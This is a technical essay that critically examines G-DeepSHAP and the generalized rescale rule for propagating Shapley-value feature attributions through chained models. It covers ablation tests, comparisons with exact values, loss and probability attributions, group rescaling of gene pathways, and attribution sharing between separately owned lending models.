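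Merrill and colleagues prove that GIG is the only method that satisfies their axioms for the functions it covers. One axiom requires that attributions not depend on the model's behavior away from the path. Points on the path may be more realistic than hybrids that combine two people's values. But Shapley values depend on those hybrids by design, so they violate the axiom, and the proof doesn't show which target is better. I think the equal split is the more useful explanation for an applicant who needed to meet both conditions.

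They also object that Shapley values depend on an arbitrary choice of how to represent absent features. A fixed baseline settles that choice, and GIG also needs a second input. Budzik describes GIG as comparing denied applicants with approved ones and averaging the results, which is a choice of baselines.

### Comparing the methods

The table assumes one explicand, $m$ features and $r$ baselines. The bias is relative to the interventional Shapley value for those baselines.

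| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Bias | Variance | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-DeepSHAP | Attributions from each component and the values passed between them | $r+1$ forward runs, $r$ backward calculations | Usually, and more runs don't reduce it | None | Any with a method that satisfies efficiency |
| Permutation sampling | Outputs only | About $m$ runs per order | None | Falls with more orders | Any |
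| IME | Outputs only | 2 runs per observation of one feature | None | Falls with more observations | Any |
| KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP | Outputs only | $r$ runs per coalition | Small, and vanishes with more coalitions | Falls with more coalitions | Any |
| Tree surrogate with cross-fitting | Outputs only | $r$ runs per coalition, plus fitting | None | Falls with more coalitions and a better fit | Any |
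| DASP | The network's layers and weights | On the order of $Kmr$ passes | Yes, even with all sizes | None for fixed sizes | Neural networks with suitable layers |
| Shapley Explanation Networks | Control over the model's design | One forward pass | None if shallow, otherwise yes | None | Only networks of this type |
| GIG | Gradients and tree thresholds | Runs at every crossing, plus integration, for each baseline | Different target | None, apart from numerical error | Smooth combinations of networks and trees that split on original features |

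## Tests of propagated attributions

The generalized rescale rule is biased for most pipelines, and how much the bias matters depends on the models and the data. Most tests of G-DeepSHAP change the features with the most credit and check whether the output moves as the attributions predict, rather than measuring the bias directly.

### The ablation test

An ablation test replaces an explicand's features one at a time, in order of their attributions, and records the output after each replacement. Chen and colleagues define it by three choices: the order of the features, the input $r$ that supplies the replacement values, and the quantity to measure, such as the predicted log-odds. Let $T_k(e)$ be the $k$ features with the largest attributions for explicand $e$. Averaged over $n$ explicands, the output after $k$ replacements is

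$$c(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} f\bigl(r_{T_k(e)},\; x^e_{\overline{T_k(e)}}\bigr).$$

Positive and negative attributions need separate tests, because their effects would otherwise cancel. Suppose three features of a linear model have attributions of 6, 3 and −2, and the test replaces each feature with its baseline value. Replacing the positive features, largest first, lowers the output by 6 and then by 3. With good attributions, the output curve for positive features therefore falls steeply at first and then levels off, and a lower curve is better. For negative features, a good curve rises quickly.

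A variant of the test first replaces all the features, then restores them one at a time, beginning with the most important.

### A recurrent network feeding boosted trees

The 2019 workshop paper used this second form. Chen and colleagues simulated a dataset called Corgroups60, with 1,000 rows and 60 features in 20 groups of three. Features in the same group have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and no correlation with features in other groups. The target is the sum of the first features from all 20 groups, plus a little noise. The other 40 features don't affect the target, but each is nearly a copy of one that does.

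An LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, extracted features from these data for an XGBoost model. Chen and colleagues explained the pipeline's predictions with the rescale rule and interventional TreeSHAP, then with IME using 4,000 samples and KernelSHAP using 2,000. All the methods used the same 20 baselines from k-means clustering. To choose the sample sizes, they increased the number of samples for a single explanation until its tenth-largest attribution stabilized.

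They then set every feature to its mean and restored the features in order of absolute attribution. After each step they measured $R^2$, the share of the target's variation that the predictions account for. The curves for all three methods rose steeply at first, and the curve for propagation was slightly higher than the other two. Chen and colleagues suspect that the gap was partly due to sampling noise in IME and KernelSHAP.

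That is plausible, since 20 groups matter equally to the target and a little noise could easily change their order. But one stable attribution in one explanation doesn't show that the ranking of 60 features had stabilized. Running the samplers longer would have tested the suggestion.

The dataset is also probably easy for propagation. Its target is a plain sum, so a pipeline that fits it well should have few interactions between features, and interactions cause many of the rule's errors.

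Restoring the features one at a time also creates very unusual inputs. If the features have equal variances, two members of a group typically differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. When the test restores a value two standard deviations above the mean and leaves its near-copies at the mean, they differ by about 14 times the usual amount. Training would have done little to make the LSTM's outputs sensible for such rows.

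### Handwritten zeros

The main test in the 2022 article used a convolutional network that extracts features from MNIST digits for a boosted tree model. The trees decide whether the digit is a zero, with an accuracy of 0.998. (About a tenth of the digits are zeros, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 0.90.)

Chen and colleagues compared G-DeepSHAP with IME, KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the pipeline's behavior near the input being explained and generally does not produce Shapley values. They drew five images at random, replaced the top 10% of positive or negative pixels, and repeated this 20 times to get 95% confidence intervals.

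| Compared with | Ablation result for G-DeepSHAP | Appearance of the other method's attributions |
|---|---|---|
| IME | About equal | Similar to G-DeepSHAP's |
| KernelSHAP | Better | Similar for some images but not others |
| LIME | Better | Shape of the digit, plus credit spread around it |

G-DeepSHAP was about an order of magnitude faster than the other methods, and KernelSHAP came second. The size of this advantage depends on how many samples the other methods used. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues gave each of them 100,000, or about 128 per pixel if divided evenly. With fewer samples, these methods would have been faster, but the two Shapley estimators would also have been noisier.

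The preprint suggests that KernelSHAP's uneven results may come from the software's default regularization, which shrinks or removes small coefficients. If so, KernelSHAP's lower score reflects that setting more than any advantage of propagation. The comparison with IME is more informative because IME is unbiased. Propagation and IME produced similar images and ablation results, which suggests that they found many of the same important pixels.

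G-DeepSHAP assigned credit to the strokes of the zero and to its empty center. With a blank image as the only baseline, the center would have received no credit, like the black pixels in the CIFAR10 experiment. Other digits often have ink in the center, so using them as baselines shows that the empty center helps the pipeline recognize a zero.

The test covers at most 100 images, one digit and one pipeline. Chen and colleagues also ran ablation tests on credit data with 22 features and on a model's loss, and the results were again close to or better than those of the samplers. For neural networks alone, they cite a study by Schwab and Karlen in which the multi-baseline method was fast and did well in ablation tests on MNIST and CIFAR images.

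### What an ablation curve can hide

An ablation test uses only the order of the attributions and, when it treats positive and negative features separately, their signs. In the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3)$, the rescale rule gave 2, 1 and −2, while the exact values were 1.33, 0.83 and −1.17. Both sets have the same signs and order, so they produce identical ablation curves.

Even a wrong order can go unnoticed. In the worked pipeline with the score $2x_1+x_2$, the exact attributions are 4, 4 and 2, and the rule gives 4.67, 2.33 and 3. The rule therefore ranks $x_3$ above $x_2$, although $x_2$ deserves twice as much credit. With zeros as the replacement values, the outputs are:

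| Test | Exact order (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Rule's order (x₁, x₃, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one at a time | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| Restore one at a time | 0, 0, 4, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 10 |

Replacing $x_1$ alone reduces the output to zero, so the first test can't show what comes after it. The second test detects the error, which is a good reason to run both.

Exact Shapley values can also score worse than incorrect attributions in an ablation test. For $f = 10\max(x_1,x_2)+4x_3$, with an explicand of ones and a baseline of zeros, the exact attributions are 5, 5 and 4. Replacing $x_1$ with its baseline value leaves the output at 14, because the maximum is still 1. A method that wrongly ranked $x_3$ first would lower the output to 10, so it would score better after one replacement but worse after two. Which method scores better therefore depends on where the test stops. The MNIST test stopped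 after replacing a tenth of the pixels, and neighboring pixels often carry much the same information.

The replacement values also affect the test result, even when the attributions are exact. In the product model $x_1x_2$ with the explicand (1, 1) and the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 2), the exact interventional values are −0.5 each, so replacing the features should raise the output. Replacing them one at a time with 2 raises the output from 1 to 2 to 4, but replacing them with 0 lowers it to zero. Replacing them with the mean of the baselines leaves the output unchanged, because the mean equals the explicand.

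Averaging the curve over many baselines instead of using one replacement input would make the test match the interventional definition more closely. The inputs would still be unnatural, but interventional Shapley values also depend on unnatural hybrids. The bigger problem for judging closeness to those values is that the test uses only one feature order per explicand, while the Shapley value averages over all orders.

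An ablation test can assess attributions separately from the quality of the model. Chen and colleagues report that TreeSHAP and G-DeepSHAP also did well on random trees and random neural networks, whose predictions are useless. The 2019 test lacked this advantage because it measured $R^2$ against the target. If a pipeline relies on a misleading feature, restoring that feature can lower $R^2$ even though the attribution is right.

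The ablation results support using G-DeepSHAP to get a rough ranking, which may be enough for debugging, but they don't support treating an attribution of 0.12 as twice an attribution of 0.06. Chen writes in the conclusion of a 2022 dissertation that there is no definitive way to evaluate feature attributions.

### A model for hip-fracture patients

Other researchers have applied the method in medicine. In *Feature importance to explain multimodal prediction models*, van de Beld, Pathak and colleagues (2024) predicted death within 30 days of hip-fracture surgery for 1,669 patients aged 71 or older, 131 of whom died in that period.

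The model uses five kinds of data. Four neural networks each turn one kind into 16 numbers, and 17 indicators of medication during surgery skip this stage. A final network takes all 81 numbers. The researchers first computed Shapley values for these numbers and added them up for each kind of data:

| Data | AUC of a network trained on it alone | Average share of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records (76 features) | 0.78 | 70.3% |
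| Vital signs during surgery | 0.49 | 10.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 0.50 | 7.3% |
| Hip X-ray | 0.50 | 7.0% |
| Medication during surgery | Not tested alone | 5.0% |

The full model's AUC was also 0.78, so the extra data did not improve on the patient records alone. The vital signs still received about a tenth of the credit, although the network trained on them alone did no better than chance. This attribution may still be accurate. Van de Beld and colleagues found that models with patient records or vital signs overfitted, and a faithful attribution should give credit to noise that a network has memorized and responds to.

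They then passed the credit for the patient records back to the 76 original features. For one patient, the model's output was 80.7%, compared with an average of 36.2%. The records contributed 46 percentage points, 8 of which came from needing help to move from bed to chair. These are points of the model's score, not of the patient's actual risk. The average score is far above the true death rate of 7.8%, probably because the training procedure gave extra weight to deaths.

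The published formula for this second step uses the total contribution of the patient records where the rescale rule uses the change in each intermediate value. With that substitution, the features' attributions would not generally add up to the records' contribution. The paper states that they do, so the code may follow a different formula or rescale the results. The formula also omits individual baselines, which propagation has to keep separate.

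The important features are medically plausible. They include urea and sodium levels, which relate to kidney function, and several measures of how much help a patient needs in daily life. But plausibility tests the model and the attributions together, and a doctor could also find the list convincing if the features were ranked somewhat differently. The paper reports no ablation test or comparison with exact values. Every component is a neural network, so the study also doesn't test propagation between trees and networks.

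*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) describes a study of Swedish cancer patients in which a hospital group sampled the whole model, since it had access to all the networks. The classifiers combine clinical notes with time series, and the researchers treated each position in the text and each time step as a feature. They hid parts of the input and measured how the prediction changed, so they didn't need to pass credit between components. They also examined how the classifiers behaved on partly hidden inputs, a sensible check for any method that relies on such inputs.

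### Comparing with exact values

The most direct test is to compute the exact Shapley values and subtract them from the propagated attributions. The credit pipeline has 22 features, so each pair of explicand and baseline has $2^{22}$, or 4,194,304, coalitions. We can run the pipeline once on each coalition's hybrid input and use the same outputs to calculate all 22 attributions.

At a million evaluations per second, one pair of an applicant and a baseline would take about four seconds, so ten applicants with 100 baselines each would take about 70 minutes. Chen and colleagues explained 1,000 applicants with 100 baselines, which would take almost five days at that speed, but a check doesn't need to include all of them.

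This pipeline's structure allows a much faster calculation. For one baseline, the fraud score depends on three features and can take at most $2^3 = 8$ values, while the credit score depends on nine and can take at most $2^9 = 512$. Therefore, 520 runs of the two scoring models give every score a hybrid can have.

The leaf-by-leaf method then works for the whole pipeline. Include each feature with probability $p$, and let $F(p)$ be the probability that the fraud score meets a leaf's conditions. Let $B(p)$ be the same probability for the ten features that go straight to the bank's model. For a feature $i$ of the credit model, let $C_i^+(p)$ and $C_i^-(p)$ be the probabilities that the credit score meets the conditions with $i$ present and with $i$ absent. The three groups share no features, so the probabilities multiply, and a leaf with value $v$ gives feature $i$ a credit of

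$$v\int_0^1 F(p)\,\bigl[C_i^+(p)-C_i^-(p)\bigr]\,B(p)\,dp.$$

The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most 21, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 11 points is exact. Summing over the leaves gives exact attributions for the bank model's log-odds. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because each feature added to the credit model doubles the number of scores to compute, though the computation is still feasible with nine features.

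Given the exact values, we can calculate the relative squared error, as in the tests of sampling methods. A lender may care more about how often the main reasons for a rejection change. Both comparisons should use the attributions averaged over all the baselines, because an applicant would see those, but the errors for single baselines would show where the averages come from.

The MNIST pipeline has about $10^{236}$ coalitions, too many to enumerate. Estimates from a long sampling run must therefore replace the exact values, and their standard errors limit how small a bias the comparison can detect.

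We could also reduce the number of coalitions by grouping the features. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) does this to test heatmaps for medical images. It treats each imaging modality as one player, so four modalities would have only 16 coalitions. It computes each modality's exact Shapley value for the model's performance and compares it with the sum of the positive heatmap values in that modality.

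However, a group-level check of propagated attributions can miss errors within the groups. If we treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the worked pipeline as one player, the exact values are 7 for the pair and 3 for $x_3$. The rule's attributions have the same totals, so they would pass, even though all three are wrong when each feature is its own player.

Chen and colleagues suggest methods with stronger guarantees for high-stakes decisions. In a pipeline as small as the credit example, anyone who can query all three models can do this by computing the exact values. If separate companies own the models and won't share access, no single party can compute them, and Chen and colleagues regard G-DeepSHAP as a promising alternative.

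## Losses, feature groups and separately owned models

People often want to explain something other than a pipeline's raw output. A bank may prefer to explain a probability rather than log-odds, and a developer may want to know which features caused a wrong prediction. Both can add a component to the end of the pipeline and use the generalized rescale rule to pass credit back through it. Chen and colleagues also propose the rule for companies that keep their models private, and they present a related rule for summing credit over groups of features.

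### From log-odds to probabilities

Let a model's log-odds be $z^e$ for the explicand and $z^b$ for the baseline, and let $g$ convert them into the number we want to explain. We then multiply every log-odds attribution by the same factor, which is this last component's multiplier:

$$c = \frac{g(z^e)-g(z^b)}{z^e-z^b}.$$

For example, suppose two features have log-odds attributions of 3 and −1 against a baseline with log-odds of 0. The log-odds rise to 2, and the probability rises by 0.381, from 0.5 to 0.881. Multiplying each log-odds attribution by 0.381/2, or 0.190, gives probability attributions of 0.571 and −0.190.

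If the underlying model is linear, the exact values are 0.532 and −0.151. The rule uses one slope for both orders, but the second feature lowers the probability by 0.231 if it switches first and by only 0.072 if it switches second, because the log-odds are then already at 3, where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

With one baseline, the features keep their order of importance, but with several they may not. Take an explicand with log-odds of 2 and two baselines, and suppose that a different feature accounts for the whole difference from each:

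| Baseline log-odds | Log-odds attributions | Probability attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | (−4, 0) | (−0.117, 0) |
| 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.381) |
| Average | (−2, 1) | (−0.058, 0.190) |

The first feature matters more on the log-odds scale and the second on the probability scale. Chen and colleagues also found that rescaling TreeSHAP's log-odds attributions to probabilities changed the ranking of important features. They consider probabilities easier for non-technical readers. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* favors log-odds for adding and subtracting, because log-odds correspond to amounts of evidence.

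Log-odds and probabilities are easy to confuse. A GitHub user, asstergi (2018), was surprised that a SHAP plot for an XGBoost classifier showed values outside the range 0 to 1. Someone replied that these were log-odds and suggested relabeling the axis with probabilities. Relabeling makes the plot easier to read, but it doesn't turn the attributions into shares of the change in probability.

SHAP's tree explainer explains the raw output by default. It can also explain the probability or the log loss, but according to an older version of SHAP's documentation, only under the setting that treats features as independent. That restriction makes sense because the scaling factor is computed using a baseline's log-odds, which the path-dependent algorithm doesn't have. According to a footnote in the preprint, the generalized rescale rule makes these loss attributions possible. TreeSHAP's exactness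 therefore applies to the log-odds but not to the loss.

### Which features caused the error

The log loss measures how badly a predicted probability $p$ fits what happened. It is $-\ln p$ if the event occurred and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it didn't. To explain it, we use the same factor with the loss as $g$. In the example with log-odds attributions of 3 and −1, the result depends on the outcome:

| | Event occurred | Event did not occur |
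|---|---|---|
| Loss at the baseline's log-odds | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Loss at the explicand's log-odds | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| Factor | −0.283 | 0.717 |
| Loss attributions | (−0.849, 0.283) | (2.151, −0.717) |

A negative loss attribution means the feature improved the prediction. The first feature raised the predicted probability, which reduced the loss if the event occurred and increased it otherwise.

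We also use the explicand's outcome to calculate the loss for each baseline, so the average loss from which the attributions start differs between people who died and people who survived. This is why the explainer's expected value in SHAP's *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model* is a function of the label instead of a single number.

Chen and colleagues tested loss attributions on NHANES surveys from 1999 to 2014, which come in two-year cycles. They trained a boosted tree model to predict death on the first five cycles (1999–2008) and tested it on the last three (2009–2014). To simulate a data error, they converted people's weights from kilograms to pounds in the last two cycles. Someone who weighs 80 kg is then recorded as 176, which the model treats as kilograms.

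The error lowered the test AUC only from 0.868 to 0.860, so someone monitoring overall performance could easily have missed it. The attributions for the prediction were skewed in the affected cycles, but their general shape was the same as in the training data, and Chen and colleagues note that the problem would also have been hard to see there without coloring the points by cycle.

Loss attributions revealed the unit error in weight among people who had died. Many of the misclassified people had a loss attribution for weight that exceeded the expected loss. The error did not show up clearly among survivors. In this model a higher weight lowers the predicted risk of death, so the wrong unit reduced the loss for people who survived. The attributions described the model correctly, but among survivors they made a data error look like an improvement.

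Loss attributions also require the outcome, which for mortality can take years to observe. Comparing the average weight across cycles would have revealed the wrong unit immediately. Loss attributions are more useful when many features have shifted and we need to know which shifts make the predictions worse.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a shift they had not created. The model's loss was much higher in the later surveys than in the training data, and blood lead appeared to be one reason. Blood lead's attributions for the prediction looked similar in both periods, but its attributions for the loss were much higher in the later one. To check this, they took the ten people with the largest loss attributions from each period and replaced their blood lead values with the average. This affected the model's performance more in the test data than in the training data.

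They call this a substantial covariate shift, meaning a change over time in the distribution of the features. Overfitting could produce the same pattern, because boosted trees usually have a lower loss on their training rows, even if nothing changes over time. Loss attributions for people from 1999–2008 who were not in the training data would help separate the two explanations.

In an ablation test on 1,000 training rows, replacing the features whose loss attributions were most negative raised the loss far more than replacing those whose prediction attributions were most negative. Replacing the features whose loss attributions were positive lowered the loss, which choosing features by their prediction attributions could not do. Compared with IME, KernelSHAP and LIME, G-DeepSHAP did best on the negative features and was very competitive on the positive ones. It was also about 100 times as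 fast, since explaining the loss adds only one multiplication per feature and baseline to TreeSHAP's computation.

### Adding up credit for groups of features

Gene expression data can contain thousands of features, and a biologist may care more about pathways, which are sets of genes that work together. If every gene belongs to exactly one set, we can add up the attributions in each set. The total stays the same, so efficiency still holds.

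As in the worked pipeline, the sum of the attributions in a group can differ from the credit the group would get as a single player. Summing is still a reasonable convention, because it keeps the groups consistent with the individual attributions.

Real pathways overlap, so simple sums count some genes twice. Chen and colleagues correct for this with the *group rescale rule*. They first put all genes that belong to no set into a residual group. Let $\phi^0_{G_j}$ be the simple sum for group $j$. The rule scales all the groups by one factor, so that together they have the same total as the features:

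$$\phi_{G_j} = \phi^0_{G_j}\,\frac{\sum_i \phi_i}{\sum_k \phi^0_{G_k}}.$$

Suppose three genes have attributions of 1, 2 and 3, and the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The group sums are 3 and 5, which add up to 8, although the genes' total is 6. Multiplying each sum by 6/8 gives 2.25 and 3.75.

The fraction is upside down in the article's equation 33 and in Chen's dissertation. Multiplying by 8/6 would give 4 and 6.67, moving the total further from 6. The version above fits the article's description of the rule in words, as a correction for excess credit from shared genes.

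Even the corrected rule can go wrong when the attributions have different signs. An alternative is to split each shared gene's credit evenly among its groups, which preserves the total without any rescaling:

| Gene attributions | Simple sums | Group rescale rule | Shared gene split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3, 5 | 2.25, 3.75 | 2, 4 |
| (4, −3, 1) | 1, −2 | −2, 4 | 2.5, −0.5 |

In the second row, the simple sums add up to −1 and the genes' total is 2, so the factor is −2. It reverses the signs of both groups' sums, and the result still satisfies efficiency. If the simple sums had added up to zero, the factor would be undefined. Chen and colleagues mention that the elements of a group could have different weights but did not test this. Anyone who uses their rule on overlapping groups should at least check that the factor is positive and not far above 1.

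### Genes for Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer

Chen and colleagues applied the rule to two models of gene expression data. One predicted whether a person had Alzheimer's disease, with a test AUC of 0.959, and the other predicted the stage of breast tumors, with an AUC of 0.932. The gene sets came from KEGG, a database of biological pathways. To validate the attributions, the authors searched the literature for links between the most important genes or pathways and the disease:

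| Model | Gene or pathway | Earlier finding |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | SERPINA3 | Overexpression in prion diseases |
| Alzheimer's | UBTD2 | Connection to frontotemporal dementia |
| Alzheimer's | Glyoxylate and dicarboxylate metabolism | Identified separately from metabolic biomarkers |
| Alzheimer's | TCA cycle | Abnormal in the brains of people with the disease |
| Alzheimer's | Purine metabolism | Related substances altered in early stages |
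| Breast cancer | UBE2C | Correlated with tumor size and grade |
| Breast cancer | Ubiquitin-proteasome pathways | Involve many relevant proteins |
| Breast cancer | Purine metabolism | Differs between highly and slightly metastatic cells |

This is weak evidence. The studies cited for the two Alzheimer's genes concern other brain diseases, and purine metabolism appears for both models. So much research has been published on both diseases that a search might also find some support for pathways chosen at random. Repeating the search with random pathways, without knowing which list came from the model, would show whether the model's pathways have more support. Large pathways may also rank high because their scores are summed over more genes, and comparing them with random gene sets of the same size would be a good control for that.

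It is also unclear which models the experiment used. The main text describes neural networks, but the preprint's appendix describes boosted trees with the same two AUCs and gene attributions computed with TreeSHAP. If the appendix is right, those attributions were exact, and the experiment tested only the grouping step.

### Three companies and one applicant

Data brokers sell scores that describe how people behave, and a lender may use several of these scores. Chen and colleagues cite a 2014 study by the US Federal Trade Commission in which one broker had 3,000 data segments on nearly every American consumer.

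For the generalized rescale rule, the companies can leave their models where they are and exchange numbers:

1. The bank and the score providers agree on a numbered list of baselines.
2. Each provider scores the applicant and all the baselines and sends the scores to the bank.
3. For each baseline, the bank divides the change in its prediction among its inputs. It sends each provider the credit that the provider's score received.
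4. The provider divides this credit by the change in its score, multiplies its own features' attributions by the result, and averages over the baselines.
5. The provider returns one number per feature, and the bank adds the averages for its own features to the list.

With nine credit features and 100 baselines, as in the lending experiment, the credit company sends 101 scores for one applicant, receives 100 numbers and returns nine numbers. It needs to send the baseline scores only once for all applicants.

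The numbering matters because each credit belongs to one change in score. Suppose the applicant's score is 580, with a credit of −0.2 against a baseline with a score of 720 and a credit of 0.1 against a baseline with a score of 440. If the credit company swaps the two baselines, it divides −0.2 by 140 and 0.1 by −140. Its attributions are wrong but still add up to the credits it received, so the bank doesn't notice. The bank would be safer sending multipliers instead of credits. With the same swap, the returned attributions would sum to 0.05 on average instead of −0.05, and the bank could detect the error.

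Agreeing on baselines is harder if the companies have data on different people or can't share identities. They could pair their rows at random, so that a baseline combines one person's credit history with another's bank statements. The calculation still works as long as the bank uses the score for that credit history. But this compares the applicant with composite people whose credit histories and bank statements are unrelated, which changes the attributions.

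### The lending experiment

Chen and colleagues simulated the three companies with the HELOC dataset of anonymized applications for home-equity credit. They removed one feature, an external risk estimate, because it was itself an opaque score. The models predict whether an applicant will repay within two years.

Despite its name, the "fraud" score comes from a model that, like the others, was trained to predict repayment. Its inputs are the months since the applicant's oldest and newest accounts opened and the number of accounts opened in the past year. The final model had a test AUC of 0.681, so it ranked applicants only moderately well. According to the preprint, the bank's model was trained on scores that both scoring models had produced for their own training rows. Such scores tend to look more reliable than they are, so the bank's model may have given them too much weight. The authors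 avoided this problem in their mortality ensemble by using held-out data.

The experiment covered explanations for 1,000 applicants, with 100 baselines each. In the ablation test, which replaced the top five positive or negative features, G-DeepSHAP was competitive with the best methods. It was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME. It was about ten times as fast as LIME and performed much better than LIME.

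The fraud and credit scores were extremely important in the bank's own model. Propagating the attributions back through these scores showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the oldest account, with an older account counting in the applicant's favor. The credit score relied on the number of months since the last delinquency, with a low number indicating a good risk.

That second finding is odd, because a recent missed payment should count against an applicant. The likely cause is that HELOC uses negative numbers as special codes, including −7 for people who have never had a delinquency. If these codes stayed in the data, people with no delinquencies have some of the lowest values. The attribution may describe the model accurately, but "too many months since your last delinquency" would be a confusing reason for a rejection. A lender would need to translate such codes before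 showing anyone the explanation.

One research group had all the models and data, so the simulation tests the attributions but not cooperation between companies. Real companies would also have to match records, agree on baselines and decide how much to disclose.

### What the numbers give away

Chen and colleagues write that the exchange lets institutions keep their models private. The institutions don't share code or weights, but others can still learn something about the models from the numbers they exchange.

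A linear credit model would be the easiest to reconstruct. If feature $i$ has the coefficient $\beta_i$ and the score's multiplier for baseline $b$ is $M_b$, the credit company returns

$$\beta_i\,\frac{1}{r}\sum_{b} M_b\,(x^e_i - x^b_i),$$

where $r$ is the number of baselines. The bank knows the multipliers. If it also has the credit histories, it can divide by the rest of the expression and get $\beta_i$. One applicant is enough to recover every coefficient for which that expression isn't zero. A neural network or a large tree model would take many more applicants to imitate.

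The credit company can also learn about the bank's trees. If no tree has a threshold between the applicant's score and a baseline's, the score gets zero credit. A nonzero credit therefore proves that at least one tree has a threshold between them, and with enough applicants the company could narrow down the bank's cutoffs. The bank can't prevent this by averaging over the baselines first, because the provider needs a separate number for each baseline.

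A provider could also misreport its attributions, since the bank can check only that they have the right sum. If a score depended heavily on an applicant's address, the provider could assign that contribution to payment history without changing the total. Chen and colleagues hope their method will help guard against hidden discrimination, but for that purpose an outside auditor would need to query the provider's model directly.

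Model-agnostic methods can work for separately owned models, although the paper argues that they cannot because they need access to every model. They need only the models' outputs, which a provider can supply without sharing its model. For permutation sampling, the bank could choose a random order for each baseline and ask the credit company for the score after each of its nine features switches. This takes eight extra scores per baseline, or 800 per applicant with 100 baselines, and gives unbiased estimates. If the providers sent every score that a hybrid can have, the bank could compute the exact values.

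Sampling would disclose more than propagation, since the bank would see how individual features move the score. A provider might refuse for that reason, or accept because the number of queries is limited. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on how much disclosure the bank and the provider can agree on, and the claim that only propagation is possible seems too strong.

### Reasons for a rejection

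The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they reject an application, and Chen's dissertation cites these "adverse action notices" as one source of the demand for explanations. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the reasons to be specific, so lenders cannot just tell applicants that they did not reach a qualifying score.

The regulation's official commentary allows lenders several ways to choose the reasons. A lender using a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results. If the score is a plain sum of points, these two comparisons give interventional Shapley values, with either the applicants who just passed or all applicants as baselines. A lender could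 use the same baselines for G-DeepSHAP, but whether the results for a nonlinear pipeline would count as similar enough is an open question.

Chen and colleagues add that many newer consumer scores fall outside both this act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender must still explain its own decision, but a company that sells such a score may have no duty to help.

A notice usually lists only a few reasons, so small errors in the attributions matter only if they change which features rank highest. For example, in the worked pipeline, the generalized rescale rule wrongly ranked $x_3$ above $x_2$, so a notice with two reasons would list $x_3$ instead of $x_2$.
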